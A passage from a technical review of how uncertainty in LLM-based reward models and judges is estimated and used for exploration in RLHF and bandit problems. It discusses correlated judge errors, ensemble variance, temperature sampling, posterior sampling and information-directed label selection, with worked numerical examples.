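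Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to what a reward model does, and compared the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. By the formulas above, a large ensemble of such models would have a spread of 0.59s while its average was off by 0.81s. The true correlation is probably lower, because an arbitrary human rating counts as an error for every model at once.

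Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, with 100 human annotations per item as the reference. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. He converts this into a number of independent votes:

M / (1 + (M − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

This is s² divided by the squared error of the average, so it restates the earlier result. It cannot exceed 1/r, here about 2.6, no matter how many judges are added. For the ensemble with r = 0.8, it is 1.2 with five members and 1.25 with a hundred.

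A correlation of 0.39 hurts a vote more than it hurts an uncertainty estimate. Because it is below 0.5, the formulas imply that the typical disagreement is slightly larger than the typical error of the average. Still, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Disagreement would give an exploration method no reason to query any of those 29.

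*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models as judges of which response in a pair is better. The table shows results for 400 pairs from RewardBench. The first group contains small open-weight models. The second contains GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the third adds three Gemini models to the second.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Independent votes | Accuracy of majority |
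|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 frontier | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open-weight | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Among the frontier models, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among the three Gemini models (0.40). Among smaller models, errors were less correlated between different models, averaging 0.24, than between two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds, which had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. Different prompt styles did not reduce the correlation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent.

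Of the groups that included strong judges, the mix of frontier and open-weight models had by far the lowest correlation, but partly because the weak models make so many mistakes of their own. In an exploration method, those mistakes would raise disagreement on pairs that the strong models judge correctly, so much of the added uncertainty would be spurious.

Wrong reference labels may also explain part of the high correlation between frontier models' errors. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each frontier judge independently misjudges 4% of the pairs. Each would then score about 92%, as the real judges did, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.46 because correct judgments of the mislabelled pairs would be marked wrong. Their correlation with a judge that scores 66% would be 0.10, compared with the 0.07 that Hossain and colleagues measured between frontier and open-weight judges.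 The same assumption gives a correlation of 0.02 between two open-weight judges, compared with the measured 0.20, so the open-weight judges' shared errors are real. Someone would have to recheck the labels to find out how many of the frontier judges' shared errors are real.

The same ambiguity affects a result in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). A decision model called Jev graded 83 of the answers with high confidence but wrongly, according to the reference. The median grade from three LLM judges matched Jev's on 82 of them.

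Developers might avoid more shared errors by choosing ensemble members that write differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts through a file compressor. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, they share patterns of wording and structure. Tieman and Markou corrected this measure for how often each character code occurs and compared it with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance (maximum 1) was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing pairs whose answers differed in meaning had no such effect.

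Mixing model families therefore seems to lower the correlation between members' errors, but every study here still found shared errors. None of them fitted reward heads from several families to one preference dataset. The shared dataset would add a common source of error that prompted judges do not have.

### Bonuses and penalties from the same variance

A UCB rule adds a bonus for uncertainty, while Coste and colleagues subtract a penalty. Hahami and colleagues derive both from one formula. They start from the usual RLHF objective, which maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has drifted from the original. (This β is the strength of the drift penalty, not the factor that scales an interval.) They then ask what single number should replace the reward r when the reward model supplies a whole distribution for it. There are two answers:

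optimistic: β log E[exp(r/β)]

pessimistic: −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The optimistic version treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is good and averages it over the possible rewards. In the pessimistic version, an imagined adversary may shift the distribution towards low rewards but pays a price for every departure from it. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(r/β)] = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the two formulas become

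μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β)

The three rules of Coste and colleagues are special cases of the pessimistic version. A very large β gives the mean, a β close to zero gives the minimum, and normally distributed rewards give the penalised mean with λ = 1/(2β).

Any fault in the variance therefore affects the bonus and the penalty equally. In the example with r = 0.8, the ensemble's variance is 0.2, while the squared error of its average is at least 0.8. With β = 0.5, the bonus or penalty is 0.2, but one based on the actual squared error would be at least 0.8. If all members agree exactly, both formulas return their common score, however wrong it is. Spurious variance makes the correction too large. The arbitrary constants that gave three agreeing reward models a standard deviation of 4.5 would move the score by about 20 points, upwards for an explorer and downwards for a cautious optimiser.

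The simplified formula, a normal approximation, can also be too pessimistic on its own. For the scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 with β = 0.5, the exact pessimistic value is 0.11, but the approximation gives −4, although no member scored the response below 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because five or ten scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. They stress that the result is only as reliable as the variance it uses, and they give a derivation but no experiments.

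Penalties and bonuses call for different variances. A penalty should cover the whole expected error, because a language model in training will exploit an overrated response whether or not more data could correct the response's score. For a bonus, the variance should include only the part of the error that observed outcomes would correct.

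## Can variation in a language model's own answers serve as uncertainty?

Developers who prompt an LLM to predict rewards, instead of training reward heads, have no ensemble, so they have to get the reported uncertainty from the LLM's own output. They can do this in four ways.

| Signal | How developers obtain it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variation | Ask the same question several times | The spread of the output distribution at the chosen temperature |
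| Rewording variation | Ask the question in different words | How much the prediction depends on the wording |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a probability or an interval | A second prediction, about the size of the error |
| Simulated outcomes | Have the model generate future outcomes one after another | How much such outcomes would change the prediction |

An exploration method needs an uncertainty estimate for each option that shrinks as fast as the option's observed outcomes reveal its expected reward.

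### What the temperature changes

An LLM writes each token by drawing from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Developers choose a temperature τ, which reshapes this distribution by raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. When τ is close to 0, the LLM almost always writes the most probable token.

Suppose an LLM predicts a click rate of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% at temperature τ = 1. The standard deviation of its answers is 0.063. This falls to 0.043 at τ = 0.5 and rises to 0.073 at τ = 2. If a site used these standard deviations as standard errors, it would treat the prediction as if it came from about 60 readers at τ = 1, 140 at τ = 0.5 and 50 at τ = 2, even though the prompt contains the same evidence each time.

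Sampling at temperature 1 is easier to justify than sampling at other temperatures, because a pretrained model's samples then follow the distribution it learned. But that distribution is over the next piece of text. After a list of clicks and non-clicks, the next piece is another click or non-click, so the samples include the randomness in whether an individual reader clicks. Russo and colleagues warn against confusing clicks with click rates in this way.

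### Lowering the temperature over time

In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to imitate Thompson sampling by starting the LLM at a high temperature and lowering it from round to round. Their method, TS-LLM, gives the LLM the features and rewards of all earlier choices, uses it to predict a reward for each option, and picks the option with the highest prediction.

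The experiments tested TS-LLM with GPT-3.5-Turbo on synthetic problems with 16 options, each described by four numbers, and four kinds of reward function. The baselines were LLMs that choose an option directly, using the best of 32 prompt designs from earlier work. TS-LLM had lower regret on all four kinds of problem. With a linear reward function, lowering the temperature over time also beat the fixed temperatures tested.

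Two further tasks used real text and ten options, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3. When the options had meaningful names, TS-LLM did about as well as asking the model to choose directly. When the options were bare numbers standing for product tags, TS-LLM did much better, and its lead was larger with 30 options. These results favour having the model predict rewards over having it choose directly. They are weaker evidence that variation in its answers can serve as uncertainty, because the baselines did not include an ordinary Thompson sampler.

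An idealised case shows why lowering the temperature helps. Suppose rewards have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and an option has n outcomes so far. Its expected reward is then uncertain by σ/√n, which is the spread Thompson sampling should use. The next outcome also includes noise, so it is uncertain by σ√(1 + 1/n), and an LLM with perfect predictions would sample with this larger spread at τ = 1. For a normal distribution, temperature multiplies the variance by τ, so the right setting is

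τ = (σ²/n) / (σ²(1 + 1/n)) = 1/(n + 1)

The ideal temperature for an option therefore falls as its number of observed outcomes grows, so it differs between options. If a site has shown article A 1,000 times and article B five times, the formula gives 0.001 for A and 0.17 for B. The formula is only approximate in practice, because an LLM writes a number token by token. TS-LLM uses one temperature for all options and lowers it as the rounds go on. A setting of 0.001 would make B's spread about 13 times too small, and a setting of 0.17 would make A's about 13 times too large. Such a schedule also doesn't account for bias. If the LLM still underrates B when the temperature approaches zero, the site stops showing B.

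Sun and colleagues' second method, RO-LLM, doesn't use the LLM's variation at all. It sets the temperature to 0 and gives every option except the one with the best prediction a probability of

1 / (μ + γ · gap)

where the gap is the difference from the best prediction, and μ and γ are constants. With μ = 2 and γ = 50, an article with a predicted click rate 0.2 below the best gets 8% of rounds. It keeps getting them even if the prediction is confidently wrong, so the site collects outcomes that could correct it. If the prediction is right, this costs about 170 clicks over 10,000 rounds. RO-LLM had higher regret than TS-LLM in the synthetic tests, but its results varied less between runs.

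### Rewording the question

The spread in predictions across rewordings of a prompt also may not shrink at the right rate as outcomes accumulate. Suppose rewording shifts the predicted click rate with a standard deviation of 0.02, regardless of the outcomes in the prompt. The spread is then 0.02 after both five showings and 5,000. For a true rate of 0.6, the standard error falls from 0.22 to 0.007 between those points, so the site would explore too little at first and too much later.

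A model can make the same error under different wordings of a prompt, just as the members of an ensemble can share an error. Hossain and colleagues' prompt styles did not make LLM judges' errors less correlated. Averaging over wordings can still make the prediction itself less erratic.

Developers can also vary which past outcomes the prompt contains. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) includes such a method, In-Context RL, among its baselines. It puts each past episode into the prompt with a fixed probability and relies on the resulting variation in the LLM's choices for exploration. In a task where the agent had to find a three-digit code, lowering that probability from 1 made the results worse. Leaving out past guesses creates variation but also removes information about the code.

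### Asking for the uncertainty

Ye and colleagues point out that a predicted click rate has no sample size attached. Asking the LLM for an interval supplies one. Suppose the LLM puts the rate between 0.27 and 0.53 with 90% confidence. Under a normal approximation, this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.079, or about 40 pseudo-observations. An interval from 0.36 to 0.44 corresponds to about 400. In the earlier example, the site lost about 13 clicks with a prediction worth 40 pseudo-observations and 1,000 with one worth 400, although the two predictions differ only in the interval the LLM wrote.

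A stated interval is also an LLM prediction, so it may have its own systematic bias, but developers can check it. If they collect 90% intervals for many past articles with well-measured click rates, about 90% of the intervals should contain the true rate. Passing this check supports using the intervals on similar new articles. However, the intervals can still be far too narrow for some group, such as articles with question headlines, because the check averages over all articles.

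### Having an LLM carry out posterior sampling

Arumugam and Griffiths extend stated confidence to a written account of everything that is known and unknown about a task. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes this general approach as using natural language as an implicit posterior, for cases in which an explicit one is hard to define. The algorithm is posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, which applies Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps. Three LLMs share the work:

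1. The first reads the written summary and produces one plausible hypothesis about the task.
2. The second chooses the actions that are best under that hypothesis.
3. After the episode, the third updates the summary with what happened.

The simplest test was a bandit with five options, one paying off 60% of the time and the others 40%. All three LLMs were GPT-4o, and the initial summary described in words a Beta distribution for each option. The third LLM kept count of successes and failures, and the second had little trouble picking the best option under a hypothesis. Sampling was the weak step, because even at temperature 1 the first LLM often produced hypotheses that favoured whichever option had the most successes so far, which made the method nearly greedy. At temperature 1.2, the method behaved more like Thompson sampling and had lower regret than the classic algorithm over 100 rounds.

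That comparison used only 20 runs of the LLM method, and a somewhat greedier rule can do better over such a short period by exploring less. Arumugam and Griffiths expect the nearly greedy behaviour to cause linear regret over longer periods. Because the counts were available, ordinary software could have sampled exactly from the correct Beta distribution. LLM sampling is more useful when the distribution has no known formula.

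One such case is the code task, in which the agent has eight attempts to find one of 720 codes and learns after each digit whether it is correct, misplaced or absent. Another is the word game Wordle. In both tasks, the method explored more effectively than three LLM agents from earlier work, although none of its prompts told it to explore. The feedback has no noise, so each answer permanently rules out hypotheses, and the sampler only has to propose something consistent with the summary. RiverSwim, a task with random transitions, was harder. With GPT-4o, the method failed on a three-state version. With o1-mini, it had about as much regret as the classic algorithm, but it had planning problems again in a larger version.

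A customer service task tested the LLM's stated probabilities more directly. The agent had 20 turns to find the cause of a customer's problem, and GPT-4o also played the customer and the judge. GPT-4o first listed possible causes with a probability for each. The method often succeeded, but sometimes the true cause was missing from the list. Bayesian updating cannot repair this, because a cause that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. In a second version, the researchers added the true cause to the list and let GPT-4o assign its probability. The method then did far better than the other agents. Developers could not do this in real use, since it requires knowing the answer, but the improvement shows that the fault was in the list.

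### Filling in outcomes that have not happened

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* starts from the idea that a site would have nothing left to explore if it could see every future reader's response to every article. Epistemic uncertainty then comes from outcomes that are missing, and a model that predicts the next outcome can fill them in. Each round runs as follows:

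1. For every article, start a row with the real outcomes so far.
2. Have the model predict the probability that the next reader clicks, given the headline and the row.
3. Draw a click or a non-click with that probability and add it to the row.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, treating the imagined outcomes as real, until every row is full.
5. Show the article with the highest average in the completed table.
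6. Discard the imagined outcomes, record the real one, and start again.

Step 4 separates epistemic uncertainty from noise. The paper compares a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same unknown side. A model should predict 50% heads for the first toss of either coin. After one imagined toss, the prediction for the fair coin stays at 50%, while the prediction for the other goes to 0% or 100%.

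The same mechanism works for article B after two clicks in five showings. If all click rates were equally plausible at the start, the model predicts 3/7 = 0.43 for the next reader. An imagined click raises the next prediction to 4/8 = 0.50, and an imagined non-click lowers it to 3/8 = 0.38. Early imagined outcomes therefore raise or lower the predictions for the rest of the row. The averages of many completed rows follow the same Beta distribution that Thompson sampling would draw from, without anyone having to write that distribution down.

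The next table compares this with two shortcuts. For long rows, it gives the standard deviation of the number used to rank article B.

| What the site generates | After 5 showings | After 5,000 showings |
|---|---|---|
| One next outcome | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| The average of many independent next outcomes | near 0 | near 0 |
| The average of many outcomes, each depending on those before it | 0.175 | 0.006 |

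The first shortcut, generating one outcome, never stops exploring because a single outcome is mostly noise. The second, averaging independent outcomes, hardly explores because the average reproduces the prediction of 0.43. In the paper's experiments on synthetic problems, which used the same trained model for both, the first led to linear regret and the second behaved like a greedy rule. TS-LLM also ranks options by one generated reward each, and relies on its temperature schedule to avoid exploring forever.

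The resulting spread depends on how much imagined outcomes change the model's predictions. If one click raised the prediction for B by only 0.01 instead of 0.07, and the model otherwise updated like a count, the standard deviation would be about 0.065, which would be appropriate for an article with more than 50 showings. The paper suggests that developers could use a prompted LLM as the sequence model, but such a model may change its predictions too little or too much in response to the outcomes in its prompt. The paper's experiments use models trained on past sequences of outcomes.

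One experiment used about 11,000 articles from a Microsoft news dataset. The sequence model combined a small language model that processed the headline with a network that processed the click record. For 2,280 articles outside the training data, the intervals from completed rows contained the true click rate as often as they should. An ensemble of 50 networks did extremely poorly on this test. According to the paper, this is because an ensemble estimates the average click rate of articles with a given headline, while the site needs the rate of one particular article. Articles with equally promising headlines can have different click rates, and agreement among the networks about the average doesn't show how much those rates vary.

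With ten articles to choose from, the versions that read headlines had the lowest regret, but their advantage over a Thompson sampler that ignored headlines was modest. The method also requires a lot of computation. The experiments generated 500 outcomes per article, so each decision among ten articles took 5,000 predictions.

### From prediction loss to regret

The paper proves that the expected regret per round, with K options and T rounds, is at most

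√(K ln K / (2T)) + √((K/2) · (ℓ − ℓ*))

Here ℓ is the sequence model's expected log loss, summed over all T outcomes of one option, and ℓ* is the loss of the true distribution. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that outcomes for one option carry no information about the other options, and that the order of outcomes doesn't matter. Both the loss and the regret are averages over the same population of tasks.

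The first term is the usual bound for Thompson sampling with a correct model, which is 0.034 for ten articles and 10,000 rounds. The second term accounts for the model being wrong, and it can be large. An excess loss of 0.002 adds 0.1 to the bound. At an excess loss of 0.2, the bound reaches 1 and is no longer useful, because regret per round can never exceed 1. Averaged over 10,000 outcomes, an excess loss of 0.2 is 0.00002 per outcome, which developers would easily overlook. A model that keeps predicting 0.4 for articles with a click rate of 0.6 accumulates 0.08 of excess loss with every outcome, so it passes 0.2 at the third.

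The second term also does not shrink as T grows. More rounds usually correct a wrong prior when outcomes arrive regardless of what the model predicts, but here the model's predictions determine which outcomes are observed. If an article is the best in the model's completed tables with probability below 1/T, the site will show it less than once on average over the T rounds. The paper's example with safe and risky options, described earlier, shows that the resulting loss per round can be constant. Generating more imagined outcomes does not help, because they come from the same biased model.

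Simchowitz and colleagues' bound for wrong priors gets worse per round as the horizon grows, but the new bound does not, because the two measure the error differently. When applied to priors, the new bound uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the prior rules out something that can happen. It would be infinite for GPT-4o's list, which omitted the true cause.

Still, the theorem lets developers work on part of the problem before exploring. They can compare two sequence models on past outcomes, and the one with the lower expected loss has the better guarantee. They can't compute the guarantee because ℓ* is unknown. The past outcomes also need to be representative. If an earlier policy rarely showed headlines phrased as questions, developers have few chances to discover from the data that the model underrates them. And since the bound is an average, a model can have a low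 excess loss overall and still do badly on a rare kind of headline.

### Choosing questions by their simulated answers

Simulated outcomes can also measure what a query would teach. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, study how to learn about a person or object by asking a few questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on past sequences of questions and answers. For each candidate question, the model simulates possible answers, adds them to the prompt, and predicts the answers to a set of target questions. The method asks the question with the largest expected information gain:

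current entropy of the target answers − expected entropy after the simulated answer

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and seeing one toss doesn't make the next more predictable, so the gain is zero. If the coin always lands on the same unknown side, seeing one toss lowers the entropy of the next from 1 bit to 0, so the gain is 1 bit. The rule therefore ignores questions whose answers are merely noisy.

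The method was tested on a political opinion survey, students' answers to maths questions, and a game of Twenty Questions with 800 objects. In each trial, it chose questions from 20 candidates to help it predict the answers to five others. On all three datasets, it was more accurate than both an untuned LLM given random questions and a fine-tuned LLM that chose questions by their similarity to the targets. Its confidence also matched its accuracy closely after one, four and eight questions. With the same fine-tuned model, choosing questions by information gain beat choosing at random most clearly when the person's answer was rare in the population. Typical answers are a poor guide in these cases, so the choice of question matters most.

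Their theory has the same limitation as the regret bound. It guarantees performance on real answers only up to a penalty that grows with the distance between the true and simulated distributions. If the model wrongly treats a predictable difference between people as noise, the simulated gain from asking about it is zero, so the method has no basis for selecting that question.

Simulated outcomes are the only one of the four signals with a proof linking them to regret. The proof requires a sequence model that predicts whole sequences nearly as well as the true distribution does. Training on representative past outcomes can bring a model closer to this, but there is no such assurance for a prompted LLM. Stated intervals can be justified by checking them against measured rewards for similar options. To serve as uncertainty, sampling variation would need an accurate predictive distribution and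 a temperature set separately for each option. Rewording variation lacks even a conditional justification, because nothing ties an LLM's sensitivity to wording to the number of outcomes it has seen.

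## What have exploration experiments with language-model reward uncertainty shown?

Most exploration experiments with language models use a trained reward model and represent its uncertainty with an ensemble or an approximate Bayesian method. In these experiments, explorers that use this uncertainty usually do better than those that ignore it. How much the results reveal about systematic bias depends on where the labels came from.

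### Deciding which comments to publish

Felicioni and colleagues turned four labelled text datasets into a moderation task, in which a model decides whether to publish each comment. Publishing a harmless comment earns a reward of 1, publishing a toxic one earns −0.5, and blocking any comment earns 0.5. If a comment is toxic with probability q, publishing it earns 1 − 1.5q on average, which is more than blocking earns only when q is below one third.

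In the largest dataset, about 36% of the comments are toxic. If a model can't yet tell toxic comments from safe ones, its estimated reward for publishing is 0.46. Blocking earns 0.5 whether a comment is toxic or safe, so a greedy rule would block everything and never learn which comments are safe. Some greedy runs did get stuck on the worse action, and greedy results varied widely from run to run.

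The researchers compared the greedy rule with Thompson sampling, using GPT-2 with a new output layer as the reward model. They tried four ways of drawing a plausible reward function:

- Dropout switches off a random tenth of the neuron outputs for each decision.
- The diagonal Laplace approximation puts a normal distribution around each trained weight and treats the weights as independent.
- Last-layer Laplace does this only for the output layer, but includes the correlations between weights.
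- An epinet is a small extra network that reads the embedding and a random vector, and adds its output to the prediction. Each random vector gives another plausible reward function.

Last-layer Laplace had the lowest regret on all four datasets, over 20 runs of 100 batches of 32 comments. The epinet also beat the greedy rule on all four. Dropout did no better than greedy on two datasets, and diagonal Laplace did no better on one. Repeating the experiment on one dataset with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model gave a similar ranking.

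Last-layer Laplace amounts to Bayesian linear regression on the embedding, so its uncertainty shrinks with data even if the embedding lacks features that matter. In these experiments, the rest of the language model kept training too, so training on outcomes could improve the embedding.

### Which pair should get a label?

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared exploration rules for choosing which pairs of responses to show a rater. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses, an exploration rule picked two, and a simulated rater chose between them. The reward model was a head on Nano's frozen embedding. The rules that needed uncertainty estimates used ten such heads.

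Progress was measured on 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, the reward model picked the best of 100 responses, and the simulator gave the probability that a rater would prefer that response to an ordinary one from Nano.

Double Thompson sampling, which picks the best response under each of two plausible reward functions, performed best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. It also clearly beat the best rule that ignores uncertainty, which favours responses with high predicted rewards. Infomax, which picks the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most between heads, did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. This fits the concern that Infomax uses queries on responses already known to be poor.

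In a single example, a reward model trained with double Thompson sampling recovered from a wrong prediction that its uncertainty estimate had allowed for. The simulator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. The model at times put this probability below 50%, but its interval of two standard deviations still extended above 50%. After 40,000 queries, labels had corrected its prediction to above 50%, while the reward model trained without uncertainty ended up below 50%.

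All the learning curves eventually levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. If they are right, the remaining error is systematic bias that more labels would not remove. But the curves could also have levelled off because the learner kept only its latest 3,200 labels, or because even a perfect reward model could only pick the best of Nano's 100 responses, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the curves alone.

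### A hundred networks that start out disagreeing

Asghari and colleagues extended this work to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model whose responses improve during the experiment. Their reward model is an epistemic neural network, meaning a network that takes an extra input, the index z, which selects one plausible version of its prediction. It has these parts:

- a backbone, the part of the language model that produces the embedding;
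- a main head that gives the best single estimate of the reward (z = 0);
- 100 small prior networks with random weights that never change;
- 100 larger networks that learn from the labels, each paired with one prior network (z = 1 to 100).

The extra networks add well under 5% to the parameter count. For each z above 0, the model adds the outputs of a prior network and the trained network paired with it. The trained network learns a correction that makes the sum fit the labels. Where there are no relevant labels, there is no correction to learn, so the members' predictions still differ because of their random priors.

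The table shows an idealised example with two members. Raters have often compared responses like those in the familiar pair, and they choose the first 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The new pair is unlike anything in the data, and the trained networks still output a reward difference of zero for it.

| Pair | Member | Prior network | Trained network | Sum | Probability that raters prefer the first response |
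|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Familiar | 2 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 73% |
| New | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| New | 2 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 23% |

Without something to keep them different, heads trained on the same labels may all extrapolate in the same way and agree where they have no evidence. Dwaracherla and colleagues addressed this by penalising each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. They also tried output scales of 0.1, 1 and 10 for the heads and kept the best-performing one. The initial disagreement was therefore tuned for performance and did not estimate how wrong the reward model was likely to be.

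Because all the networks read the same embedding, random priors also cannot reveal a difference that it leaves out.

### One batch of queries

Asghari and colleagues process 64 prompts at a time:

1. The current language model writes sixteen responses to each prompt. It draws each token from the five most probable ones, to make the responses more varied.
2. Of the 120 possible pairs for each prompt, the one with the highest variance in choice probability goes to the simulated rater, so the batch produces 64 labels.
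3. The labels update the main head and the backbone.
4. With the backbone frozen, the same labels update each of the 100 trainable networks separately.
5. The reward model's scores then update the language model, which writes the responses for the next batch.

In step 5, the training signal for a response is its predicted probability of winning minus one half. A response with a predicted 70% chance of winning gets +0.2, and the other response in the pair gets −0.2. The researchers add a small positive constant to every signal because earlier versions of online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Ensemble disagreement affects only which pair gets labeled.

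The later study uses the variance rule even though double Thompson sampling beat it in the earlier study. One possible reason is that the language model now changes. As it improves, it writes fewer poor responses, so the variance rule has fewer chances to waste queries on them. The later study doesn't compare the two rules.

### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty?

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched a standard offline method trained on 200,000. That is a tenfold gain in data efficiency, but it combines several changes. The paper compares four methods:

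| Method | Source of the responses | Pair that gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Original language model | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | Language model retrained every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online RLHF | Current language model | Random pair from sixteen responses |
| Information-directed exploration | Current language model | Highest variance among 120 pairs |

In the win-rate curves, periodic and online RLHF both outperform offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration outperforms all three. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter article on the paper, also concludes that periodic and online training help but do not close the gap with information-directed exploration. Learning online and choosing queries by uncertainty therefore both contribute to the gain, although Asghari and colleagues quantify only their combined effect.

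The comparison between the last two methods better isolates the effect of choosing which pair to label, since that is the main difference between them. Both use current responses and similar training rules. The full method also has a more complex main head, but the paper reports that this head did not improve the other methods. Online RLHF differs from offline RLHF in more ways, because it uses fresh responses, adds the positive constant, and trains the language model on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

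*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tests more directly whether ensemble disagreement is useful, by using it to decide which prompts need an outside label. Each ensemble member votes for the best of twenty responses, and the entropy of the votes measures disagreement. With four members, the entropy is 0 if all choose the same response and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. In each batch, a separate reward model that stands in for the rater labels the prompts with high entropy. For the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair of responses it is most confident about. These synthetic labels train the language model but not the ensemble.

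As a control, the researchers sent the same average share of prompts to the outside reward model but chose them at random. Choosing by disagreement gave a higher mean win rate over three seeds at every label budget, so the benefit came from which prompts were labeled, not just from using fewer labels.

The same reward model supplied both the labels and the win rates in that control. The researchers also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a different language model judges the responses. The table shows length-controlled win rates at the end of training. SEA, the method from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, also explores with an ensemble but doesn't use disagreement to choose which prompts get labels.

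| Starting model | Before training | Online training without exploration | SEA | AERO | Labels used by SEA | Labels used by AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% | 14.2% | 15.3% | 45,300 | 31,500 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 27,300 | 18,300 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 45,300 | 27,300 |

AERO was clearly ahead of SEA only on Qwen. It roughly matched SEA on the other two models, using 33% fewer labels on Llama-3-8B and 40% fewer on Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama-3-8B results come from a single run, and the performance difference on Llama-3.2-1B is smaller than its standard error. The judge supplied none of the labels, but it is also a language model and may share some biases with the reward model that supplied them.

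AERO's threshold compares prompts only with others in the same batch, so it doesn't measure how much remains to be learned. On Qwen, about 53% of prompts got an outside label in the first 100 rounds, and about 47% still did in the last 200. The design can also reinforce errors that all ensemble members share. If they all underrate hedged answers, for example, they will agree on prompts where that error decides the vote. Those prompts get the ensemble's own label, which teaches the language model the error. An outside label can correct the error only if hedged answers also appear in pairs from other prompts where the members disagree.

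The length of an experiment can also affect its results. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared several methods over three rounds of training. Performance fell in the second round and recovered in the third, and the paper suggests that exploring uncertain regions can reduce performance in the short term. But performance fell more with ordinary training, which had no exploration bonus, than with the paper's own method, so exploration cannot fully explain the drop.

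### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would match a billion offline labels with only a million of its own. They did not measure this thousandfold gain. They fitted the following curve to the win rates of each method and extended it:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If the efficient method has exponent b₁ and the offline method has exponent b₂, the number of labels the offline method needs to match the efficient method's win rate at n labels grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂).

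For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b₁/b₂ must be about 2.2. A ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230-fold at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.6 would give about 5,200-fold, so small errors in the fitted exponents change the projection a great deal. The projection also assumes that the offline curve holds up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment.

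The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. Systematic bias could make either curve level off before that, as all the curves did in the 2024 study. If the efficient method levelled off first, the gain would stop growing. If the offline method did, no number of offline labels would let it match the efficient method. The measured tenfold gain doesn't depend on this assumption.

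### What a simulated rater leaves out

In the Gemma experiments, Asghari and colleagues simulated human raters with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they trained on real human feedback. The simulator scores the two responses to a prompt, converts the scores into a choice probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and samples a choice from that probability. They also used the simulator to compute the win rates on 1,000 new prompts.

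For a given pair, let f be the learner's predicted choice probability, s the simulator's, and h the true share of people who would choose the first response. Then

f − h = (f − s) + (s − h)

The labels can reduce only f − s, and the win rate uses s as the truth, so the experiment cannot detect s − h, the simulator's error relative to people.

Suppose people prefer a hedged answer to a plain one 60% of the time, but the simulator chooses the hedged answer only 40% of the time. With enough labels, all members of the learner's ensemble will predict 40%. If the language model then switches from hedged to plain answers, its measured win rate against the old version on these prompts will be 60%, but people would prefer the new version only 40% of the time. This is plausible because all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised a hedging phrase.

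The simulator also makes the learner's task easier because its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the learner assumes the same formula. Real preferences can be circular, which a single score per response cannot represent, but the simulated ones never are. Google developed both Gemma and Gemini, so the learner and simulator may share biases from similar pretraining text. Predictions that reflect those shared biases would count as correct.

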